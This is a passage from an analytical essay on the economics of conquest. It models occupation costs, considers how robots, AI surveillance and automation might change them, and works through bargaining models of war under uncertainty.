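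These ratios give rough values of k if we assume some prices. Suppose a conqueror can extract a third of a territory's output, a little less than Germany took from France in 1941. Fielding a soldier costs a rich country $500,000 a year and a poor country $70,000. The territory produces either $50,000 or $2,500 per inhabitant each year. In the rich territory, the conqueror can then extract $16.7 million a year from a thousand people, and 20 soldiers from a rich country cost $10 million, so k is 0.6.

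| Territory | Conqueror's soldiers | k at 2.2 per 1,000 | k at 5.7 per 1,000 | k at 20 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | Expensive | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Rich | Cheap | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Poor | Expensive | 1.3 | 3.4 | 12 |
| Poor | Cheap | 0.18 | 0.48 | 1.7 |

These values cover only the cost of the garrison, not the production lost to flight, strikes and sabotage. But they help explain why the historical evidence seems so contradictory. Liberman found that a conqueror holding a rich and quiet country gives up very little of the gain. A rich country that occupies a poor and rebellious one spends many times what it could extract.

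They also show where cheaper occupation would matter. If k is 12, the cost of the garrison must fall by more than nine tenths before conquest can break even, and until then a threat of conquest is not credible. If k is 0.07, cheaper occupation would save almost nothing. The largest effects should come between these extremes, for example where a rich country faces a rich but hostile neighbour. A valuable mine or oil field in a poor country is another likely case, because the conqueror may need to hold only a small part of the territory.

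### Why people resist or collaborate

Controlling a hostile population can take nine times as many soldiers as controlling a quiet one, so k depends heavily on how people respond to an occupier. Liberman explains the response mainly by repression, but fear was only one reason the French cooperated. According to Occhino and colleagues, most of the French political class thought that working with Germany served the country's long-term interest and that an orderly transfer of resources was better than a violent one. The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor* adds that in 1941 French leaders expected Britain to surrender soon and wanted a good place in a Europe under German rule. They handed over more money and labour than the armistice required. A government that expected Germany to lose would have had less reason to hand over the extra.

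Brooks suggests that people in Eastern Europe may have stayed fairly calm only because of Soviet subsidies. If so, the cost of control included those subsidies as well as the troops.

There is also evidence that harshness can make an occupation more expensive. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* finds that armies fighting insurgents abroad need fewer troops per inhabitant when they try to win people's consent than when they rely on coercion. The Punjab campaign, in which critics alleged hundreds of disappearances and summary executions, still took 115,000 men. This does not quite refute Liberman, because armies may turn to coercion where resistance is already strong, and most insurgencies arise in places very unlike wartime Belgium or France. Repression seems to work best where an occupier can act through an existing administration, and where people depend on wages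 and rations that it controls. Without those conditions, the occupier has to rely much more on its own troops.

### Conquest since 1945

Conquest was common for centuries, but since 1945 few states have tried to take over another state entirely. North Korea tried in 1950 and Iraq in 1990, and outside powers intervened against both. Iraqi soldiers searched the computers of Kuwait City's banks, but the money had already been transferred out electronically. Brooks cites this as an example of wealth that can be moved out of a conqueror's reach. States have more often seized part of a neighbour's territory, and they have sometimes kept it. Israel has held the Golan Heights since 1967, and Russia took Crimea in 2014 with very little fighting.

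Russia attempted a much larger conquest with its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. That September it declared four more regions annexed without fully controlling them, and by 2025 it held about a fifth of the country. The fighting has killed or wounded hundreds of thousands of soldiers, and Russia has had to offer large signing bonuses to draw recruits away from civilian jobs, which is the opportunity cost that Coe and Markowitz describe.

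Behind the front, Russia has relied on the kind of control that Liberman thought effective. Its authorities made medical care, pensions and property rights depend on taking Russian citizenship. Many residents had already fled, and the fighting left cities such as Mariupol in ruins. A territory with fewer people needs a smaller garrison, but it also produces less, and whoever holds it has to pay for rebuilding.

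## Whether automation makes occupation cheaper

People account for most of the cost of a garrison. An army has to recruit, pay, house and relieve its soldiers, and some of them die. If machines could do most of their work, conquest might become profitable in places where it has not been before. This argument has four premises: machines replace soldiers in the garrison; automated surveillance replaces informers and much of the police; the conqueror can run what it seizes without local labour; and a growing share of the world's wealth is in forms that are easy to seize, such as minerals, energy and machinery, rather than in what people know.

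Cheaper soldiers and surveillance would reduce what the conqueror spends, while the changes in labour and wealth would increase what it gains. Either effect would lower k, the share of the prize that occupation uses up, but they need not happen together, since robots could patrol a city long before they could run its economy.

Gartzke starts with how much labour occupation requires. Armies have replaced soldiers with machines in many kinds of fighting, but "heavy bombers and submarines are pretty poor at crowd control," he writes. Cheap ground robots could take over patrols and other routine duties, and a government might even run an occupation from home. He expects automation to revive ground forces in particular, after a long period when technology favoured other parts of the military.

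In *Democracy and Robots*, a set of slides from 2018, Gartzke wrote of a "possible new age of imperialism". On this account, a state can make what it needs, buy it or take it, and will take it when that is cheap. Suppose a country needs metal that would cost $10 billion a year to produce at home and $8 billion to buy from a neighbour. If seizing and holding the neighbour's mines would cost $12 billion a year, the country buys. If machines cut that cost to $6 billion, it has a reason to invade. But the neighbour can lower its price to just under $6 billion, and if it still makes a profit, both sides do better than they would in a war. Cheap occupation would then lower the price of the metal without causing a war.

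Gartzke expected conquerors to want strategic advantage more often than goods. A powerful state could overthrow a government that defied it and occupy the country, as the United States did in Iraq, but it could be more patient because occupation would cost little. Occupation costs would then matter even in some disputes over policy, because a state that can afford to govern its neighbour does not need the neighbour's government to agree.

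### Machines in place of soldiers

How much a robot garrison would save depends on who is occupying whom. In the earlier estimates for a rich conqueror in a rich but rebellious territory, 20 soldiers per thousand inhabitants cost $10 million a year and the conqueror could extract $16.7 million, so k was 0.6. If machines did the work of 18 of the 20 soldiers at a quarter of the price, the garrison would cost $3.25 million and k would fall to about 0.2. With the earlier example's values, p = 0.8 for the stronger side and a fighting cost of 0.05 for each side, the bargaining range would narrow from 0.58 to 0.26.

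In a poor territory that is just as rebellious, the same machines would cut k from 12 to about 3.9. The conqueror would save two thirds of its costs but still have no reason to invade. The machines would also save no money for a poor conqueror whose garrison soldiers cost $70,000 a year each, because a machine does the same work for $125,000. Gartzke observes that people still do much of the unskilled work in civilian industry because they cost less than the machines that could replace them.

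So far, ground robots do only a small part of a soldier's job. Both armies in Ukraine use them, mainly to carry supplies and bring back the wounded, and Ukrainian units have also sent armed ones into attacks. Israel has used remotely controlled systems to patrol its borders. Most of these machines have a human operator, so they reduce the number of soldiers in danger by more than they reduce the number on the payroll. They also work at a front line or a fence, where there are few civilians. A patrol in an occupied city has to tell fighters from civilians, search houses and deal with disputes in a foreign language, and a robot that can deliver ammunition may not be able to do any of that.

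The Pentagon's budget request for 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, but only about $210 million of that, less than 2 percent, was for ground vehicles. Judging by that request, the revival of ground forces that Gartzke predicts had barely begun.

### Surveillance and the police

An occupier needs fewer patrols if it knows whom to arrest. The best evidence on whether automated surveillance helps comes from China, where the government uses it on its own citizens. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compares local unrest with government purchases of facial-recognition technology. According to MIT News, the data covered 9,267 incidents of unrest and almost three million procurement contracts. Local governments bought more of the technology after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest.

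Police buy facial recognition technology where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with and without it would be misleading. The economists therefore estimated its effect indirectly, using weather conditions, as ScienceBlog reports. Protests are more likely in good weather, but good weather increased protests less where the police had bought the technology. This is good evidence that facial recognition discourages protest, at least in a country with a strong police force.

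The study by Beraja and colleagues is weaker evidence about k because it measured unrest, while an occupier would want to know how many police a city can do without. The Chinese police also have identity records for the whole population and officers who speak the language. A foreign army would have to capture such records or make its own, among people with strong reasons to avoid registration. Germany solved this problem in France by working through French officials. A conqueror without such help might be unable to identify the people its cameras record.

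The effect of surveillance may also wear off. *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* (2026) finds that constant monitoring in China makes people more likely to follow everyday rules, because they watch themselves and one another, but that the effect weakens as they get used to it. An occupation can last for decades, so the average effect over the whole period could be much smaller than the effect in the first few years.

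Çetinkaya and Lubrani (2026), in *When Visibility Becomes a Liability*, report that surveillance in Turkey, Serbia and Georgia has made protest riskier without ending it. Protesters have adapted by concealing their identities, managing their digital traces and organising in a more scattered way. Participation depends more on how much risk a person can bear. An occupier might therefore face smaller crowds but a resistance made up of the people least afraid of it and most practised at hiding.

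### Doing without the conquered

Workers earn more than half of all income in most rich countries, so a conqueror that kills them or drives them away destroys much of what it hoped to gain. Workers are also hard to control, and trade gives access to their work without controlling them. This would change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any work a person can. Wages would fall towards the cost of running a machine that did the same job, and people would live mainly on income from property, which is easier to take than labour.

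As a rough illustration, suppose workers earn 60 percent of a territory's income and the owners of land, minerals and machinery earn the rest. Suppose also that a conqueror can take three quarters of the income from property but only a tenth of wages, because people who keep too little stop working or leave. The conqueror then gets 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the total. If automation cuts labour's share to 10 percent and total income stays the same, the conqueror gets 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.685, nearly twice as much. A garrison that costs the same as before would then use up about a tenth of the conqueror's gain instead of a fifth.

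Gartzke makes an exception for knowledge work, which he thinks no government can coerce, because people who think for a living respond to rewards and robot police do not improve their thinking. Brooks makes a similar point about engineers.

If AI also did the knowledge work, the wealth would lie in data centres, power stations and factories. A conqueror could guard these more easily than it could supervise engineers, but it might not capture them in working order. The owners could delete the software or run it from another country, and the defenders could wreck the machinery before they left. Defenders have no comparable way to destroy ore in the ground. Automation should therefore make mines and oil fields tempting targets well before it does the same for advanced economies.

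Trade and investment would also remain alternatives to conquest. Brooks attributed Canada's safety partly to American firms' freedom to buy Canadian companies. If human labour lost its value, minerals would make up more of what the United States might want from Canada, but American firms could still buy the mines. Conquest would be more attractive than investment only if the owner refused to sell, or if holding the mines by force cost less than buying them.

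### Why the colonial empires ended

If the rising cost of labour helped to end the colonial empires, machines that replace that labour cheaply might help to bring empires back. Gartzke and the economist Dominic Rohner set out the historical part of this argument in *The Political Economy of Imperialism, Decolonization, and Development* (2011). In their theory, a new technology gives some states a military lead, and they expand while conquest is cheap. The lead shrinks as military technology changes and spreads, and labour becomes more expensive, so an empire costs more to hold. Economic development also lowers the return from seizing land, minerals and capital. Great powers eventually do better to buy what they need from abroad than to rule the places that produce it.

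Automation would affect each part of this theory differently. It would directly reverse the rise in labour costs. It could give some states a new military lead, but only until others copied the machines. Robot soldiers would not reverse the falling return from land and minerals, which would rise only if civilian production came to depend less on people and more on resources.

Gartzke writes that military automation reverses most of the trends that led to decolonisation, at least where there is something to appropriate. This seems too strong, because a robot garrison makes a colony cheaper to hold without making it more valuable, and rich countries might still prefer to trade. Gartzke himself argues that ancient Rome might have conquered all of Europe and Asia with modern weapons, but that in an economy able to build them, commerce would have been far more appealing than conquest.

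### The value of soldiers' lives

Labour also becomes more expensive in another way, because rich societies put a higher value on each life. Corneo (2024), in *Economic Growth and Imperialism*, builds a model on this alone and ignores the material costs of war. A strong state can demand tribute from weak ones. Most rulers of weak states pay, but a few fight, and the strong state occasionally loses. It then gets no tribute, and some of its people die. Corneo shows that demanding tribute is worthwhile roughly when:

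tribute ÷ income > μ × q ÷ (1 − q) × V

Here q is the probability that a demand leads to a lost war, μ is the share of the strong state's people who die in it, and V is the value of a life divided by what a person consumes. V rises with income because people who already consume a lot gain little from consuming more but lose a great deal by dying. Corneo shows that this holds if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, and most estimates suggest it does.

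Suppose the tribute is 1 percent of income, q is 0.1, μ is 0.01 and V starts at 4. The right-hand side is about 0.0044, less than the tribute's 0.01, so the state demands tribute. If extra consumption loses its worth at a typical rate, V equals 5y − 1, where y is income relative to its starting level. When income has doubled, V is 9 and the right-hand side is 0.01, so the tribute only just compensates for the risk. If income rose further, a government that cared about its people's welfare would give up the empire.

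Suppose that robots cut the deaths in a lost war to a quarter. Tribute becomes worthwhile again, but only until income reaches 7.4 times its starting level, so a single fall in casualties delays the end of the empire but doesn't prevent it. In this example, deaths would have to keep falling towards zero, at least as fast as income grew, for the empire to remain worthwhile forever. Corneo thinks it implausible that deaths could fall to zero, since some attacks, such as suicide bombings, will always get through.

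Corneo admits that the historical record fits this prediction badly. Most empires ended through violence, and their rulers rarely gave them up by choice. If so, expensive labour cannot be the full explanation in Gartzke and Rohner's theory either. Corneo argues that leaders hold on because they come to see dominance as their country's mission and would lose their self-respect if they abandoned it. An empire may then continue even at a loss, and most citizens have little reason to object, because they would gain only slightly from its end.

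Leaders of this kind would pay for an expensive occupation anyway, so cheap machines would change their decisions less than those of a government that weighs the costs. But automation might make rulers less answerable to their people. Gartzke argues that machines that can suppress a foreign population can do the same at home, and that a government with less need for workers and soldiers has less reason to share power with them. A ruler who can ignore the public can also ignore most of a war's costs to the public, which narrows the bargaining range even if k stays the same.

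### Military prowess and civilian productivity

Robots don't need pensions, but they use steel, chips and electricity that could have gone into civilian production. Under Coe and Markowitz's formula, which accounts for this lost production, if AI multiplies civilian output per unit of resources by a and military prowess by b, the cost of a given conquest is a/b times what it was. AI therefore makes conquest cheaper only if it raises military prowess by a larger factor than civilian productivity.

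Their figures for the Persian Gulf are a benefit to the United States of $82 billion a year and a cost of at least $198 billion, so conquest breaks even when b/a is about 2.4. The table applies the formula to several cases. Because $198 billion is a lower bound, these are the most favourable results the conqueror could expect.

| Case | Cost, $ billion a year | Benefit, $ billion a year | Profit or loss |
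|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates for 2003 | 198 | 82 | −116 |
| Productivity × 3, prowess × 6 | 99 | 82 | −17 |
| Productivity × 3, prowess × 9 | 66 | 82 | +16 |
| The same, but the target is twice as hard to conquer | 132 | 82 | −50 |
| Productivity × 3, prowess × 3, prize worth three times as much | 198 | 246 | +48 |

The target's defences matter because the attacker will not be the only side with AI. If a sixfold or ninefold rise in the attacker's prowess comes from machines that the target can also buy, much of that gain goes into overcoming the target's machines.

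Fighting and policing may also improve at different speeds. Suppose occupation made up three quarters of the American cost, productivity triples, and AI also triples effectiveness in fighting. The fighting would still cost about $50 billion a year. To bring the total down to $82 billion, machines would have to make occupation forces nearly 14 times as effective for the resources they use. Excellent combat drones would not achieve this if soldiers still had to patrol the streets themselves.

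Investment is a rough guide to whether productivity or prowess is likely to grow faster. Stanford University's *AI Index* (2025) put private US investment in AI at $109 billion in 2024, before much of the recent growth. That is about eight times what the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems in 2026. The two categories do not match exactly, but the gap is consistent with the civilian lead in innovation that Coe and Markowitz found. On this evidence, AI would make conquest less profitable.

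However, spending is an imperfect guide, because armies can use what companies develop. Software that lets a delivery robot find its way along a pavement could do the same for a patrol robot. Military prowess can therefore rise quickly without much military research. It might rise faster than civilian productivity, because armies have automated so little of occupation that they have more left to gain. Given the investment figures, it is reasonable to expect a to exceed b for now, but a sudden advance in policing machines remains possible.

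### When machines do nearly all the work

Conquest still has an opportunity cost when robots do the fighting, because a factory that builds a patrol robot could have built something else. The more useful that alternative is, the more the patrol robot costs. Even if machines replaced labour completely, conquest would become cheaper only if b exceeded a.

But the value of the prize could change. If machines can build more machines, labor no longer limits production, but land, minerals and energy still do, so they become more valuable relative to manufactured goods. Let v be the factor by which the prize's value rises. Conquest then breaks even when b × v ÷ a is about 2.4. In the last case in the table, prowess rises no faster than productivity, so the cost of conquest does not fall, but conquest is still profitable because the prize is worth three times as much.

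This adds a term to Coe and Markowitz's condition, and nobody knows how large v would be. It could be below 1 for oil, if solar or nuclear power replaced it, and well above 1 for a scarce metal. Full automation would make it easier to find substitutes for scarce materials, which would limit how far their prices can rise. Still, a government that tracked only a and b could overlook a growing motive for conquest.

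### How resistance would change

Gartzke expects a weaker side facing an occupier's robots instead of soldiers to attack the occupier's leaders, supply lines, allies and civilians. The occupier can replace lost machines, so destroying them puts little pressure on its government compared with killing people. The Somali warlord Mohamed Farrah Aidid persuaded President Clinton to pull out of Mogadishu by killing 18 Americans. With no soldiers to attack, someone in Aidid's position would have to find victims elsewhere.

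Sabotage could undo much of the saving from a robot garrison. In the rich but rebellious territory, machines cut k from 0.6 to 0.2. If people who used to ambush patrols blow up pipelines and power lines instead, wasting an extra fifth of what the conqueror could extract, k goes back up to 0.4. The bargaining range is then 0.42, compared with 0.58 under human soldiers and 0.26 under robots without the extra sabotage. Attacks on the conqueror's own cities would also add to the cost and keep the number of deaths in Corneo's formula above zero.

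Resistance of this kind is difficult, though. Most insurgents can reach a patrol in their own town more easily than a city a thousand miles away. Some would refuse to kill civilians, and Gartzke points out that they may then have to give in. Others would see that they could not win and accept terms at the start, so some territories might change hands without much violence. How much resistance raises k therefore depends on geography and on what people are willing to do, which have little to do with robots.

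Another objection is that machines cannot make people accept a new government. An occupier that wants to tax a modern economy needs people to keep honest accounts, repair what breaks and turn up for work. Robots can clear a street, but they can't do much if many people work slowly and hide their income. Even a mine depends on roads, water and power lines that run through populated areas, where hostile residents can cut them.

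How much consent a conqueror needs depends on what it wants. At 20 soldiers per thousand inhabitants, occupying a hostile territory of one million people takes 20,000 soldiers. If the conqueror wants only a mining district with 20,000 inhabitants, it needs 400 soldiers at the same ratio, plus enough to guard the road to the coast. Machines could plausibly do most of that work. The objection is therefore strong where the people are the main source of wealth, but much weaker where the wealth comes from resources in the ground.

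The people of the mining district would be in the most danger. A conqueror that needs only the ore might find it cheaper to expel them than to guard against them, and machines would carry out orders that some human soldiers would refuse.

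## Uncertainty about the other side when war costs less

If machines make occupation cheaper, the bargaining range narrows, but this doesn't necessarily make war more common. When both sides know each other's strength and costs, they can settle inside a narrow range as surely as inside a wide one. When one side has to guess the other's strength or costs, it chooses how much to demand, and a change in the costs of war may make it either bolder or more careful. The effect on the risk of war depends on what the sides don't know and on whose costs have fallen.

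### The gamble in a final demand

Suppose A makes one demand, which B can accept or reject by fighting. A demand small enough for any type of B to accept guarantees peace, but A may then get less than B would have conceded. A larger demand gets A more if B accepts but leads to war if B refuses. Because of this risk–return trade-off, a rational government may knowingly risk war, much as a house seller may risk losing a buyer by asking a high price.

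Real negotiations usually involve more than one demand, but Fey and Kenkel (2019), in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, show that when only one side has private information, a wide class of bargaining procedures leads to the same results as some ultimatum. If a weak B and a strong B both settle, they must get the same terms, since whichever got less could copy the other's behaviour. So the weaker types of B all take one deal and the stronger ones fight, just as they would after an ultimatum. The result does not cover surprise attacks, where the way a side bargains changes its chances in the war. Fey and Kenkel also found that real crises with an ultimatum were no more likely to end in war than those without one.

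### When A does not know B's costs

In the 1930s the British Foreign Office was fairly well informed about Germany's armaments but did not know how far Hitler would go to get what he wanted. Fey and Ramsay use this example in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* to illustrate uncertainty about the other side's costs relative to the value it places on the prize.

Suppose both sides know p, but only B knows its cost of war, c_B. A knows only that c_B is equally likely to be any value between 0 and C. B will concede up to p + c_B, so if A demands p + d, B fights whenever its cost is below d. The probability of war is then d/C.

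If A raises its demand by a small amount e, it gains e with probability (C − d)/C, the chance that B still accepts. With probability e/C, though, the increase turns an agreement into a war. A then gets p − c_A instead of p + d, a loss of d + c_A. The best demand is the one at which these effects balance, so C − d = d + c_A, and d = (C − c_A)/2. Dividing by C gives:

probability of war = (1 − c_A/C) ÷ 2

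If c_A is at least C, A demands only p and there is no war. A's cost of war, c_A, is its fighting cost plus its expected occupation cost, or f_A + p·k_A. With p = 0.5 and f_A = 0.05, reducing the occupation cost k_A from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces c_A from 0.2 to 0.1.

| Case | c_A | C | Average W | A's demand | Probability of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 25% |
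| A's costs fall by half | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 37.5% |
| War costs A nothing | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 50% |
| Both sides' costs fall by half | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 25% |
| Only B's costs fall by half | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0% |

The bargaining range has the same average width in the third and fourth rows, but war is twice as likely in the third. When only A's costs of war fall, A loses less if B refuses, so it demands more. When both sides' costs fall, A also has less to gain from a large demand, because B would concede less to avoid a war. If only B's costs fall, the range narrows and the risk of war disappears.

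The first three rows cover cheaper occupation for the side making demands. If occupation became free but fighting still cost A 0.05, the risk would be about 44 percent.

Halving B's costs reduces the risk of war in the last row because it also halves A's uncertainty about them. If B's costs ran from 0.1 to 0.5 instead of from 0 to 0.4, A would be just as uncertain, but every possible bargaining range would be 0.1 wider. With c_A = 0.1, the risk of war would fall from 37.5 percent to 25 percent. In general, the probability of war is (1 − m/s) ÷ 2, where m is the width of the narrowest possible range and s is the spread of B's possible costs, so a change that narrows the range without reducing the uncertainty makes war more likely.

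The value of the prize affects the risk of war for the same reason. Malone and Spaniel (2021), in *High Valuations, Uncertainty, and War*, find that placing a higher value on the prize can make war less likely when a state is uncertain about its opponent's material costs. If B comes to value the prize twice as much, the same material losses are half as large relative to the prize, and C falls from 0.4 to 0.2. With c_A = 0.1, the risk of war falls from 37.5 to 25 percent. The risk falls because A is less uncertain about what B will accept, even though B is more willing to fight.

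Suppose instead that B makes the offer and does not know A's costs. If B knows that occupying its cities would take a large army, it may be able to place A's costs between 0.2 and 0.3. With c_B = 0.1, the narrowest range is 0.3 and the spread is only 0.1, so B makes a safe offer. Now suppose A acquires policing machines that nobody outside its government has seen at work. As far as B knows, A's costs could be anything from 0 to 0.3. The narrowest range is now 0.1, the spread is 0.3, and the probability of war is 33 percent. If the machines were then seen to work and B could place A's costs between 0 and 0.1, B would have to offer more, but the risk of war would fall back to zero because B would be less uncertain about A's costs.

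### When A does not know B's strength

Before the 1973 war, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself but did not know, according to Fey and Ramsay, how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts. They were uncertain about Israel's strength, and the width of the bargaining range matters directly under this kind of uncertainty.

Suppose B is weak with probability q and strong otherwise. A wins with probability p against a strong B and p + Δ against a weak one. A strong B will concede up to p + f_B, and a weak B will concede Δ more. A can make the smaller demand, which both would accept, or the larger one, which only a weak B would accept. The larger demand gains A an extra Δ if B is weak. If B is strong, A gets its war payoff instead of the most that B would have conceded. Those are the two ends of the bargaining range, so A loses the whole width,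 W. The gamble is worthwhile if q × Δ is greater than (1 − q) × W, or:

q/(1 − q) > W/Δ

The critical value of q is therefore W ÷ (W + Δ). In the table, A wins with probability 0.5 against a strong B and 0.7 against a weak one, so Δ = 0.2. Fighting costs each side 0.05, and only A's occupation costs change.

| k_A | W against a strong B | Critical q | Highest risk of war A will run |
|---|---|---|---|
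| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 29% |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 67% |

When q = 0.5 and k_A = 0.4, the safe demand gives A 0.55. The larger demand gives A 0.75 if B is weak but leads to a war worth 0.25 to A if B is strong. Its average payoff is 0.50, so A makes the safe demand. If occupation is free, the war is worth 0.45 and the average rises to 0.60, so A makes the larger demand. The probability of war rises from zero to 50 percent, even though A's beliefs about B have not changed.

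With many possible levels of strength, the risk of war rises gradually as W falls. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) derives a single formula for the best offer that covers both kinds of uncertainty. If A's chance of winning is equally likely to be anywhere within a span s, the formula implies that the probability of war is 1 − W/s. With s = 0.4, that probability is zero at W = 0.4, 25 percent at 0.3, 50 percent at 0.2 and 75 percent at 0.1. Each 0.1 fall in A's costs therefore raises the risk by 25 percentage points, compared with 12.5 points in the earlier table.

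The difference comes from what A loses when B refuses. When A is unsure of B's costs, a larger demand leads to war with opponents who have more to lose and would have conceded more to avoid fighting. Each further increase therefore risks a larger loss, which discourages A from demanding more. When A is unsure of B's strength, it loses the same amount, W, whenever B refuses.

Taylor (2024), in *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty*, finds a similar pattern when a government does not know how powerful an armed group is. The government divides resources to guarantee peace when its uncertainty is low, but risks war when its uncertainty is high. Gibilisco and colleagues cite research by Tchaouchev on gunpowder artillery in the fifteenth century, when uncertainty about how well cannons worked led to more conflict. Conflict declined after later battles showed what cannons could do. Robot garrisons and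 combat drones might go through a similar period of uncertainty.

### Whether a better procedure could keep the peace

A final demand favours the side that makes it, so a fairer procedure might avoid these wars. To find out, Fey and Ramsay looked for results that hold for every procedure, including mediation, arbitration and any sequence of offers. They used the revelation principle, a theorem which shows that the outcome of any procedure can be reproduced by a simpler one in which each side reports its private information and has no reason to lie. If none of these simpler procedures can guarantee peace, no procedure can. They also assumed that either side can reject a deal and fight.

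If the sides are uncertain only about each other's costs, an arbitrator can always avoid war by proposing that A get exactly p. Both sides prefer this to war as long as war costs them anything, so the proposal works even if occupation and fighting cost almost nothing. However, the arbitrator must not offer better terms to a more determined side, because every side would then claim to be determined. Fey and Ramsay prove that a determined side can do better than a less determined one only if there is some risk of war.

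A may prefer making a final demand to accepting arbitration. In the earlier example with p = 0.5 and C = 0.4, arbitration gives A 0.5. A final demand gives it 0.525 when c_A is 0.2, about 0.556 when c_A is 0.1, and 0.6 when c_A is 0. A's gain from refusing arbitration therefore grows fourfold, from 0.025 to 0.1, as c_A falls from 0.2 to 0. Peace remains possible, but A has more reason to reject the arbitration that would secure it.

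Uncertainty about strength is harder to deal with. The strongest type of B will fight unless it gets generous terms, and every weaker type will pretend to be the strongest if that brings better terms. A procedure that always avoids war therefore has to give every type of B what the strongest one requires, and A may prefer to fight. Fey and Ramsay show that no procedure can guarantee peace when the combined costs of war are below a certain level. That level is s/2 if A's chance of winning is equally likely to be anywhere within a range of width s.

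With s = 0.4, A's final demand is safe if W is 0.4 or more. Between 0.2 and 0.4, a final demand risks war, but an arbitrator could still prevent it. Below 0.2, nobody can guarantee peace without outside resources. Fey and Ramsay suggest a subsidy from a powerful third country, which at W = 0.1 would have to be worth at least a tenth of the prize. If a fall in occupation costs narrowed the range from 0.5 to 0.1, peace would no longer be assured, and diplomacy alone could not remove the risk of war.

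### Predicting particular wars

Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argued that if uncertainty causes wars, nobody can predict which crises will end in war. State A uses everything it knows about state B when it chooses its demand. Whether B then fights depends on what A could not know, so a researcher who knows no more than A cannot predict it. Researchers may be able to identify states that could fight, but which of those states will fight is effectively random to them.

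Gartzke illustrates this uncertainty with a version of Fearon's $100 game in which war costs A $20 and only B knows its own cost. Gartzke says A's best demand is one that the average B would just accept, which makes war and peace equally likely, but this does not hold in general. Suppose B's cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $50, so the average B would concede up to $75. Demanding $75 leads to war half the time and gives A $52.50 on average, while demanding $65 leads to war 30 percent of the time and gives A $54.50. When B's possible costs are evenly spread like this, A should demand the most the average B would accept only if war costs A nothing.

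If A always tailored its offer to the average B, A's own costs would not affect the risk of war, so cheap occupation would make no difference. *How Opportunity Costs Decrease the Probability of War* (2008) concludes instead that the costs that come from economic ties make war less likely when information is incomplete. This contradicts earlier work by Gartzke and colleagues and agrees with the finding that countries that trade more fight less.

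The wider argument about prediction is stronger. If cheaper occupation raises the risk of war in a crisis from 25 to 37.5 percent, eight such crises will produce three wars on average instead of two. Historians could study all three in detail and still be unable to tell which one cheaper occupation had caused.

### What cheap fighting reveals

Uncertainty can also prolong a war. Each side learns from the fighting how strong the other is and how much it is willing to suffer for the prize, which political scientists call its resolve. In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke argues that the sides learn less about resolve when the fighting is automated. A government shows that it cares about the outcome when it sends soldiers to die, but it might send machines even if it hardly cares.

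Gartzke compares automated war with an episode of *Star Trek* in which two planets fight by computer simulation, and the citizens it counts as dead report to disintegration booths. Such a war would show how much each side was willing to suffer but not how well it could fight, while battles between robots would do the reverse. Gartzke therefore expects automated wars to be more frequent, longer and less decisive. A weaker side without robots will avoid big battles and try to outlast its opponent.

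This argument implies that automation may not make war cheaper overall. Suppose B will give in only after A has borne costs worth 0.1 of the prize. If soldiers cost A 0.02 a month, the war lasts five months. If machines cost it 0.005 a month, the war lasts twenty. A's total cost is 0.1 either way, so the bargaining range does not narrow on A's side, but B has to endure a war four times as long. If both sides expect this, they have at least as much reason to settle beforehand as they would if A used soldiers.

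Uncertainty about resolve also matters less when war is cheaper, because even an attacker that cares little about the prize will fight if fighting costs it almost nothing. Suppose a war would cost A $20 billion, and B does not know whether A values a province at $100 billion or $400 billion. A's cost is then either 0.2 or 0.05 of the province's value to A. If machines cut the cost to $4 billion, those fractions fall to 0.04 and 0.01. B still does not know how much A values the province, but the terms A will accept now differ between the two cases by only 0.03 of the province, instead of 0.15.

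The same applies to occupation. People who resist an occupier often hope that it will tire and leave, and they can learn little from a garrison of machines about whether it will. But a government that can hold a territory at almost no cost has little reason to leave, however little it values the place. Resistance that relies on waiting would then probably fail.

Gartzke's prediction is more convincing where the weaker side can hurt the occupier in other ways, for example by attacking its cities. The resolve of the occupier's public then matters again, and the weaker side can't judge it from how well the occupier's robots perform. There is no good test of the prediction yet. Both armies in Ukraine use machines in large numbers, but they have also lost so many soldiers that both governments' resolve is clear.

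### Better intelligence and forecasting

If uncertainty causes wars, AI systems that analyse satellite images, intercept messages and forecast battles might prevent them. Perfect knowledge of B's costs and strength would end the gamble in both of the cases above, but partial knowledge may not help. *Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) shows that a limited number of unreliable signals about relative strength can make war more likely than no signals would, although enough of them will eventually make peace more likely.

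The example with a weak and a strong B shows how this can happen. Let W = 0.2 and Δ = 0.2, so A gambles only if it thinks B is more likely weak than strong. If A starts with q = 0.4, it makes the safe demand and there is no war. Now A gets an intelligence system that identifies B's type correctly 70 percent of the time. If the system reports that B is weak, q rises to about 0.61 and A makes the larger demand. War follows when a strong B is reported as weak, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18.

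| Accuracy of the report | War if A starts at q = 0.4 | War if A starts at q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 0% | 40% |
| 70% | 18% | 12% |
| 95% | 3% | 2% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the right-hand column, A would have gambled anyway, and a report that B is strong sometimes stops A from doing so. So intelligence reduces the risk of war where A is already inclined to gamble and can increase it where A would otherwise be careful. The costs of occupation affect which of these applies. At W = 0.5, A gambles only if it is at least 71 percent sure that B is weak, so a report that raises its estimate to 61 percent changes nothing, but the same report can start a war if occupation becomes cheap.

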